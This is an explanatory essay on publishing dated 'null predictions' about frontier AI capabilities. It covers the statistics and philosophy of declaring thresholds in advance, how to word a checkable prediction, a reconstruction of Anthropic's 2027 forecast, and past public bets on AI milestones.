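# Null predictions declared in advance as a test of claims about frontier AI

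## What is a predeclared null prediction, and what is it for?

A null prediction is a dated statement that no AI system will do a specified thing under specified conditions. Predeclaring it means publishing it before anyone can know the result. Most such predictions concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. For example, someone might predict that before 1 January 2029, no AI-controlled robot will cook a three-course dinner from a written menu, without human help, in a home kitchen it has never worked in, well enough to satisfy three named chefs.

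The dinner is the threshold, the result chosen in advance to count as the capability having arrived. If a robot serves it by the deadline, the threshold has been breached and the null prediction has failed. If no robot does, the threshold has held. The chefs' ruling on whether a robot did so is the resolution.

"Null prediction" is a descriptive phrase that no field has adopted as a term, but people follow the practice under other names. Two people who disagree about an outcome make a wager, forecasters write a question with a closing date, and scientists preregister their hypotheses by publishing them before collecting data. AI safety policy uses tripwires, which are capability levels at which a company has promised to act. The word "null" comes from statistics, where the null hypothesis is the reference hypothesis that a test is designed to challenge. The author of a null prediction need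 not be a sceptic, since someone who fully expects the robot cook by 2027 can still publish the null prediction to give others a threshold to watch.

Five more terms recur wherever people write such predictions:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run on different models in order to compare them.
- A harness, or scaffold, is the software, tools and instructions that testers place around a model during a test.
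- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.
- A forecasting platform is a website where many people give probabilities for dated questions and the operator later rules on the answers.
- An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with delay if they are not.

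The choice of harness alone can determine whether a null prediction holds. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a model has to work out the goal without instructions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A prediction that no model would reach 90% would have held or failed depending on the harness, which its author might not have thought to specify.

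### Moving the line after the result

Researchers once treated chess, speech recognition and reading printed text as marks of intelligence, but these came to look like routine computation once machines could do them. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics replied that the machine had won by brute force and understood nothing. This habit of discounting each achievement when it arrives is called the "AI effect", and people in the field have joked about it for decades. *Quote*, Garson's post to a linguists' mailing list, collects dated versions of the joke, including an anonymous one from 1984, "If it works, it isn't AI", and a better-known one that Bertrand Meyer credited in 2011 to the AI pioneer John McCarthy.

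Some philosophers reasonably defend the reclassification. A person may sincerely have believed that only a thinking being could play grandmaster chess, then watched a search program do it and learned that they were wrong about chess. But to others this discovery looks exactly like an excuse, and a sceptic who never said beforehand what would count as intelligence cannot prove which it was.

Enthusiasts have the opposite habit of looking over the results and then announcing that one of them proves the claim. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

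Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against the main families of definition. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance, but not under those that rank systems by capability level, borrow the structure of human intelligence tests, or measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI had replaced human labour. One author did all the scoring, so the details are open to dispute, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain the different verdicts because the definitions measure different things. Even "better than the average human at cognitive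 tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much help and effort each side may use. Aguilera Briones also notes that the choice of definition affects company valuations, when regulation is triggered, and contracts that give a party rights once AGI exists.

A null prediction deals with both habits by requiring the sceptic to say in advance which dinner would be impressive and the enthusiast to say which would be proof.

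### What declaring first does to the evidence

A small calculation puts a size on the benefit. Suppose an observer is weighing two views, that AI progress is fast and that it is slow. The odds on "fast" are the probability of fast divided by the probability of slow. When a result comes in, the observer updates as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(result if fast) ÷ P(result if slow)

Statisticians call the multiplier the Bayes factor. A factor of 1 means that the result has taught the observer nothing.

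In an invented example, a threshold has a 0.6 probability of being breached by its date if progress is fast, and 0.1 if progress is slow. A breach multiplies the odds on "fast" by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. If the threshold holds, the multiplier is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. The test is worth running either way, because an observer who starts at even odds ends at 86% for "fast" if the threshold is breached and 31% if it holds.

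Now suppose that nobody declared a threshold in advance. There were twenty candidate thresholds of this kind, each independent of the others, and an enthusiast waits until the date and then presents one that fell. The observer learns only that at least one of the twenty fell. The probability of that is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88, if progress is slow, and 1 − 0.4²⁰, or almost exactly 1, if progress is fast. The multiplier drops from 6 to about 1.14.

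The sceptic's version is even weaker. Whichever view is right, at least one of the twenty will almost certainly have held, so a sceptic who looks afterwards for something that AI still cannot do will find it, and finding it does not change the odds.

| What the observer learns | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Multiplier on the odds | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one declared threshold fell | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
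| The one declared threshold held | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 31% |
| Some threshold out of 20 fell | about 1 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 53% |
| Some threshold out of 20 held | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 50% |

Real thresholds are correlated, since a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark tends to do well on the next. If twenty thresholds were always met together, they would amount to a single threshold, and the factor would still be 6. In real cases the factor lies somewhere between 1.14 and 6, and nobody can say where without knowing which candidates the speaker looked at.

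Using twenty thresholds does no harm if the author declares them all and reports every result. The observer should then expect about twelve breaches if progress is fast and two if it is slow. On the same assumptions, twelve breaches and eight holds would multiply the odds on "fast" by more than three million. The harm comes from picking which thresholds to report after seeing the results, and declaring them in advance prevents that.

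### A prediction has to risk failure

A null prediction published in advance is still weak evidence if it was very likely to come true either way. Suppose the robot dinner has a probability of 0.02 if progress is fast and 0.01 if it is slow. The dinner very probably won't happen, and the prediction's author can then claim to have been correct, but that result shifts the odds towards slow progress by only about 1%.

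The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, distinguished science from its imitations by arguing that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that could well have turned out false. His example was the test of Einstein's theory during the 1919 eclipse. The theory implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend, making the stars around it appear slightly out of place. If Arthur Eddington's expedition had found no such shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper contrasted this with astrologers, whose predictions are so vague that they can hardly fail, and with some followers of Marx, who made a testable forecast but, when events went against it, reinterpreted both the forecast and the events until they agreed. He wrote that a theory can always be rescued this way, but that it then loses its standing as science.

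Popper also held that every good theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. A null prediction does this literally, by stating that something will not happen. For example, "No AI-controlled robot will cook this dinner before 2029" rules out a specific event, unlike "AI does not really understand," which rules out nothing that anyone could observe.

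In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) makes the idea more exact. Under her severity requirement, data support a hypothesis only if it passes a test that it would probably have failed had it been false. The invented numbers above show how this works. If a declared threshold is breached, "fast" has passed a test that it would have failed with probability 0.9 if progress were slow. If an enthusiast instead picks one of twenty thresholds afterwards, that probability is only 0.12. If a declared threshold holds, "slow" has passed a moderately severe test, which it would have failed with probability 0.6 if progress were fast. With these numbers, a breach of a declared threshold is therefore better evidence of fast progress than a hold is of slow progress.

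Mayo criticizes Bayes factors, and her criticism applies to the calculation above. Someone who computes the factor for only the reported threshold gets 6, whether that threshold was declared a year ago or found by searching the results afterwards. The factor changes only if the person calculating it accounts for the search, as the step from 6 to 1.14 did. Mayo adds that a hypothesis can beat one rival without being well tested. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black" but hardly tests "90% of swans are white". Comparing only "fast" and "slow" likewise leaves out other explanations of a breach, such as a developer training a model narrowly for that one benchmark while progress elsewhere was slow.

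An old objection is that the date on which somebody thought of a hypothesis cannot change how well the facts support it. The encyclopedia entry *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who commit themselves early usually have independent reasons for their hypothesis, and it is those reasons that support it, so a lucky guess gains no support from having been made first.

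A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person's prediction about the last toss more. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, while reciting known results is not.

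For AI predictions, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Keynes is right that the date itself doesn't matter, because a threshold chosen late, but without looking at any results, provides an equally strong test. But outsiders can rarely check whether someone looked. A dated public statement shows them that the threshold wasn't chosen to fit the results, and a series of such statements lets them judge, as with the coin caller, whether the person making them understands the subject.

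### The same remedy in science

Researchers have the same trouble with their own hypotheses. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) describes a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five outcomes, finds that one improved, and decides that this was the one that mattered. This can happen without dishonesty, because hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as more predictable once it is known, can convince researchers that they expected what they found. The arithmetic resembles that of the twenty thresholds. When there is no effect, the usual significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers commit to their hypotheses and analyses before seeing the outcomes, normally in an independent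 registry, so that readers can tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards.

Striking evidence that declaring predictions in advance works comes from registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, looking at the first hypothesis tested in each. The data supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

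Declaring first doesn't explain all of that gap. The journal has also given up its power to reject a disappointing result, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. A study of medical trials gives more direct evidence about the effect of choosing an outcome afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had registered in advance, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had declared a main outcome beforehand, 2 did. Other things changed over those decades, including the supply of promising new drugs. But 12 of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so nearly half could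 have reported a success if their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome at the end.

Ordinary preregistration, without a journal's prior review, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar unregistered studies. The researchers expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group but did not find them.

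Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, suggest that the difference lies in how closely anyone checks the plans. They studied a small registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers, which Watt had helped to set up. Its administrators query nearly every plan before accepting it. They post accepted plans publicly and do not let researchers alter or withdraw them once testing has begun. Researchers who used the registry found support for 16 of 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered work from the same journals. The studies were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so Wiseman and Watt call the result indicative.

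Without such checks, papers can depart from their registrations, as has happened in sports science. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined the original registrations of 134 papers that stated a hypothesis. In 93 cases (69%), the registration contained no hypothesis or a different one from the paper.

Researchers disagree about preregistration even when departures from the plan are disclosed. Rubin (2025) argues that a procedure that permits departures has an unknown error rate, because nobody can say how many would occur if the procedure were repeated many times, and that preregistration then does not help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense. Nosek and colleagues reply, in effect, that readers are still better off seeing the original plan and the change than seeing neither. Both points hold for null predictions. An author who keeps the right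 to reinterpret "without human help" once the robot is in the kitchen can still choose what counts as a failed prediction, which the declaration was supposed to prevent, but other people can at least catch the reinterpretation because the original wording is on record.

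## What has to be fixed in advance?

Nobody could judge whether the prediction "AI will not do real research this year" came true, because "real research" has more than one meaning. A mathematician would count proving an open theorem, while a laboratory scientist may be thinking of the months spent choosing a question and dropping the ones that lead nowhere. The author could accept any result under one reading and dismiss it under the other. An author writing in December 2026 about the year 2027 would have to make ten decisions to produce a prediction that a stranger could apply.

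### From a vague sentence to a full text

The task has to be something a system visibly does, and close enough to current abilities that the prediction could fail. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supplied a good candidate in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing a useful evaluation requires deciding what is worth finding out, which is much of what people mean by "real" research.

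> Given a two-page brief that contains no research question, no AI system will complete all of these steps: choose a question about how AI models behave, design an evaluation to answer it, run the evaluation and report the results.

Without a success criterion, the author can read a competent report and object that it lacks originality. One way to avoid such arguments is to define success by what somebody would choose. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines an "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This avoids any dispute about what a model understands. But a choice that people really make is easier to check, and no company is likely to face this one, so a judge would have to guess the answer.

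> The system succeeds if at least three of its ten evaluations each win a majority vote from five professional evaluators, who promise to use in their own work whatever they vote for.

The author must then decide which systems count, and the hard part is whether to include models that companies use internally but have not released. This choice can reverse a result. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses METR's study of the AI company Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement). He writes that, on public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the acceleration is plain when the internal models are added. A prediction that the pace would not rise could therefore have held for the public models but failed once the internal ones were included.

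The gap may also widen for reasons unrelated to capability. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. A prediction about public models could therefore hold through 2027 even if an internal model does the task every day.

A prediction that includes unreleased models is hard to check because outsiders cannot test them. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on their study and saw internal performance data, but even they lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A company might also reveal in 2028 what a model had done in 2027. It is probably best to publish two predictions, because a single one would either leave out unreleased models or be hard to check.

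> This prediction covers every model that the public can use, free or paid, during 2027. A companion prediction covers unreleased models and stays open for six months after the deadline, so that companies can disclose earlier results.

The harness needs a clause because it can decide the result by itself, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. The number of attempts can also decide the result. If attempts are independent, a model with a 5% chance of success on each has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 99% chance in a hundred. Requiring three successes in ten cuts its chance of passing to about 1%, while a model that succeeds half the time still passes in about 95% of cases. Spending matters too. Mowshowitz quotes a rough figure from the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.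 A cap on spending keeps the test affordable, but it also makes the wording stricter and could exclude a capability that exists at a higher price.

> Entrants may use any harness and any tools, including the internet. Each system gets ten attempts, each costing at most $5,000 at public prices, and entrants must submit all ten results.

Human help is easy to overlook. If a researcher picks the best of forty ideas a model suggests, the researcher has done the part of the work the prediction was about. Somebody who has seen the brief can also help through the harness, by writing a promising question into the instructions.

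> Entrants hand over the finished harness before they see the brief. After that, people may restart failed equipment and approve spending, but they may not suggest, select or edit anything.

A null prediction must also specify what evidence can establish a breach. A company's announcement would give outsiders nothing to examine, and its staff's impressions are not much better. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and found that a survey of employees provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of problems with the sample and with the detail and framing of the questions. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Giving outside researchers direct access doesn't fully solve the problem if the findings stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October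 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

A null prediction can also succeed by default if nobody runs the test, because nobody can then observe a breach.

> Only complete logs of all ten attempts, open to the judges, can establish a breach. In November 2027, the author will pay for a test of the three public models that then rank highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. If the test does not take place, the author cannot claim that the prediction held.

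"This year" is also ambiguous, because a system might finish the work in December, its owners might publish in February, and the judges might vote in March.

> The system must finish its attempts by midnight UTC at the end of 31 December 2027. The judges may vote later.

An author who is the only judge never gets a second opinion, and second opinions can differ from the author's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside judges have biases too, and may mark something down if they know a machine wrote it.

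> The author now names five evaluators and two substitutes. The evaluators work for neither the author nor an AI developer. They vote on twenty unlabeled evaluations, ten by the system mixed with ten by human professionals.

Even a good judge may be unable to say whether the system met the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Someone predicting that no model would reach 24 hours would need to say beforehand whether the central estimate or one end of the interval counts. A test can also become unavailable if a benchmark's owner stops maintaining it or a panel breaks up. The human entries in the research test are a useful check on the panel's standard, because if the panel rejects them too, the standard is one that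 professionals don't meet.

> The prediction is void if fewer than three of the human evaluations win a majority, or if the panel has not voted by 31 March 2028. A void prediction does not count as a success.

Finally, the author has to commit to what they will do if the prediction fails. Otherwise, they can accept a ruling that it failed and then say the task was never the important one.

> If a model breaches the threshold, the author will state publicly within 30 days that AI has done real research, and will not add conditions. If no model does, the author will claim only that public models failed this test.

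A reader can now say what would make the finished text false, though its author may dislike that it covers one narrow kind of research and commits money to testing it.

### A company's claim made checkable

Positive predictions also need their terms fixed in advance. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote on its website that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections. This list does not include a test, a judge, a probability or an exact deadline.

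Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote for the AI safety group's blog in November 2025, filled in much of what was missing. Greenblatt inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry out virtually all AI research and development (R&D) without human help, at least about as fast as people would
- do virtually all the remote scientific R&D work of any given company, in most relevant fields
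- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He read "early 2027" as the first third of the year, then charitably extended it to the first half. If AI systems obviously cannot do any of the three by the start of July 2027, he considers the claim false. This rule identifies a clear failure better than a success, because if AI could run AI research by then but could not do most office jobs, people could still argue about whether powerful AI had arrived.

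Anthropic had given no probability either. Greenblatt took "we expect" to suggest more than 50% and "could", which the company used elsewhere, to suggest perhaps 25%. He assumed 50%, and put his own estimate at 6%. The probability assigned to Anthropic affects how much either side should learn from the outcome. At 50%, the arrival of powerful AI on time would multiply the odds in favour of Anthropic's view by about 8 (0.5 ÷ 0.06), and its absence would multiply the odds in favour of Greenblatt's by about 1.9 (0.94 ÷ 0.5). If Anthropic meant 25%, those figures fall to about 4 and 1.25.

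Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to act on the answer, so Greenblatt also worked out what should happen before then. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, and shortened its timeline to about 60% of its original length so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

| Date | Milestone inside a leading AI company | Position in early December 2026 |
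|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day | Probably reached, perhaps slightly late |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks | Speed probably reached; task length not shown for public models |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take many months | Speed possibly reached; task length not shown for public models |
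| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge software projects from scratch if the results are easy to check | At least partly reached |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | No public evidence that it does |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI R&D | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists | Not yet due |

The two measures in the table seem to have diverged. For task length, Greenblatt proposed halving METR's time horizons, his guess at the difference between benchmark tasks and a company's internal work. By early March, METR had measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Half of that is 6 hours, just short of a working day, while the June milestone required two weeks. Public models have improved since then. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*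 that the abilities that matter for AI R&D were progressing fast but getting harder to measure.

The speed of engineers suggests something very different, though only by inference. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses that figure to infer how much researchers' labour has sped up. Computing power also drives progress, so a doubling overall requires better algorithms to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Those algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about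 twelve times, using internal models.

If those numbers are right, the company has passed the September milestone of five, but they are very uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Near the bottom of that range, Cotra's reasoning would imply only a modest speed-up in labour. The staff's figure has the usual weaknesses of self-report. Some of the disagreement may also reflect the choice of systems and dates, since the fast figures rely on internal models in the autumn and the slow one comes from a public model in March.

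The title of Greenblatt's April 2026 post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, describes something close to the autumn milestone for huge software projects (SWE means software engineering). Full automation looks further away. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes near full automation by the end of that year. That would be months too late for the claim. But progress has also been faster than Greenblatt expected. He had predicted that by the end of 2026 engineers would be working about 1.75 times as fast and AI would be completing tasks of nearly a day.

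Greenblatt set out beforehand what each side should concede. If 2026 went as he expected, Anthropic should admit its error and make new predictions. If the milestones were met through June, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. If progress fell between the two, he would expect AI to advance sooner and Anthropic should expect it to advance later, though he said this might depend on the details. The year has come closest to this middle case. In April, Greenblatt moved his forecast earlier, as he had said he would, nearly doubling his probability that AI will fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Anthropic never agreed to the milestones, so a missed milestone does not commit the company to anything and could mean that Greenblatt reconstructed its view wrongly.

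Anthropic has deliberately delayed the initial training of its next Claude model from November to January, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, the company's defenders can blame the delay, and the 2025 claim has no clause to settle whether that excuse is valid. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition is reasonable, but forecasters who use it should state how long a delay must be to count as substantial, because otherwise any pause could excuse a failed forecast.

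### Keeping the text from drifting

Anthropic's claim also exists in several versions. On its website, Anthropic announced that powerful AI "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027. In a formal submission to the US government that same month, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The website credited its forecast to an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. As Greenblatt points out, Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. A critic can therefore quote the website while a defender quotes the essay. Registration prevents this by fixing one dated text that its author cannot change without notice.

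The simplest method is to publish the prediction and save a copy in a public web archive, which gives outsiders a record of the wording and the date. An author who wants to keep the text secret for a while, perhaps so that developers don't train for the task, can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, so when the author later releases the text, anyone can check that it matches. Someone could still publish hashes of twenty predictions and reveal only the one that came true, so the author should also announce how many there are.

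Programmers often use Git to record successive versions of files. Each saved version, or commit, has an identifier computed partly from the one before, so altering an old version changes every later identifier. But the date on a commit comes from the author's own computer, and an author can rebuild the whole history before showing it to anyone. The record becomes trustworthy once other people hold copies. A registry or forecasting platform provides stronger evidence because a third party holds the text and its date, and a platform usually supplies the judge as well. In exchange, the author gives up some control over the wording and the ruling.

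*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) applies the Git method to small language models. Howe tried to predict when each model would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Induction depends on an internal component that forms first. From 30 training runs, Howe derived a rule that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 training steps after this component reached a set strength. Howe published the rule in a commit and then trained ten models of a kind the rule had not been tried on. Induction had to appear within the interval in at least seven of them, and it did in all ten. In a second test, with a different artificial language, it did in nine of ten.

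Howe also committed to "kill criteria", results that would count as the failure of a method or hypothesis, and reports that four were met. One of these ended work on a detector that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. The detector raised false alarms on new runs and turned out to have been responding mostly to the experimenter's own interventions.

The frozen plans also exposed badly chosen criteria. Howe had planned to compare forecasting methods only by how well they ranked the models from earliest to latest. A rival method based on the training error tied on that measure, although it typically gave 50 steps of warning and the other method gave 975. Because the plan was public, Howe had to report the comparison as a failure before proposing a better one.

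Howe's experiment covered a single ability, in trained models with at most two layers. Companies building frontier models cannot repeat a training run thirty times to calibrate a rule, and for most abilities of concern nobody knows of an early internal sign. The registration was also weaker than it could have been, because Howe kept the commits in a personal public repository and registered nothing with a third party.

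## How have public predictions that AI would not do something fared?

In 1968 David Levy, the chess champion of Scotland, bet a group of AI researchers that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. The stakes grew to £1,250. At the deadline in 1978, Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day. He lost one game but won the match, so his null prediction held. He later offered a prize to any program that could beat him, and in 1989 Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him in four straight games.

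Levy chose a good threshold because the result of a chess match is easy to judge. He also took a real risk, as his loss of one game to Chess 4.7 shows. His prediction covered only ten years, so his defeat in 1989 doesn't count against it, but it was a mistake to conclude from his win that computers would never beat strong players.

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a computer and with people, and tries to tell which is which. The $20,000 stakes go to the winner's preferred charity. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) argued that people learn most of what they know through their bodies and never write it down, so a smart judge would recognise a machine that had learned from books.

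*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules of the wager. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

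These conditions are strict, but the rules have gaps. A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must win. If one is enough, a computer with a 30% chance in each trial would pass a three-trial session about 66% of the time. The deadline in Kapor's headline prediction is "by 2029", while the rules give Kurzweil until the end of that year. The rules also bar judges whose intelligence has been enhanced by machines, including external computers, and by 2029 a literal reading could exclude anyone who uses a chatbot at work. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member can fix such problems.

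The wager remains open, with a final session due in 2029. Kurzweil may call one sooner if he raises the money. In October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *By 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing Test*, gave him an 85% chance of winning.

### Three sceptics who were overtaken

In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan (2023) reasoned in *AI Bet!* that new technologies fall short of what was promised at least 95% of the time. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and an A-minus counts as an A. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may throw out a flawed exam and substitute an older one.

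Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in the Bet On It post *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he at first thought his earlier blog post was in the training data. He then tried an exam from a new course that had no past papers. Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 got the top score.

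The bet requires six exams, so the two Caplan tried cannot settle it, and no formal settlement seems to have followed. But he had allowed AI six years, and it reached the standard on those two exams in a few months. Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets, according to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, but the base rate probably misled him on this one. A reader commented under his original post that someone who relies on the base rate will be right about most inventions but wrong about every one that changes the world.

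In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor that image generators would be able to combine the objects in a prompt correctly by 1 June 2025. At the time they could draw the right objects but often combined them wrongly, for instance by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. Vitor thought that fixing this would take something close to full human intelligence. They agreed on five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. A model would make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle disputes. Alexander gives the stake as $100, but Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later graded the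 images, put it at $3,000.

That September, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had got three prompts right. His readers disagreed, and Surge AI's graders accepted only one. What was meant to be a bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe, and a red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew the claim. In January 2024, Surge AI gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. This infuriated people on prediction markets, where traders had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%. By Alexander's count, a newer Imagen got three right in December 2024, but he could not get the grader to confirm it.

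The bet ended on schedule on 1 June 2025, when ChatGPT's 4o model got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern ruled for Alexander, accepting the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander conceded that the graders had probably been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some details right by luck.

After the bet was settled, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, responded in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that AI had therefore mastered building wholes from parts. Marcus had a point, because GPT-4o still failed when Alexander gave it a more crowded scene. Alexander replied that people also lose track of a long enough description. Results on the five prompts could not show which view was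 right, since both men expected a model to fail at some level of complexity.

The mathematician Daniel Litt gave up on his prediction before any AI had reached his threshold. In March 2025 he bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be writing number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, by March 2030. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, recorded that the AI would get no detailed guidance on the mathematics and could spend $100,000 on computing per paper, and that Litt would be the judge.

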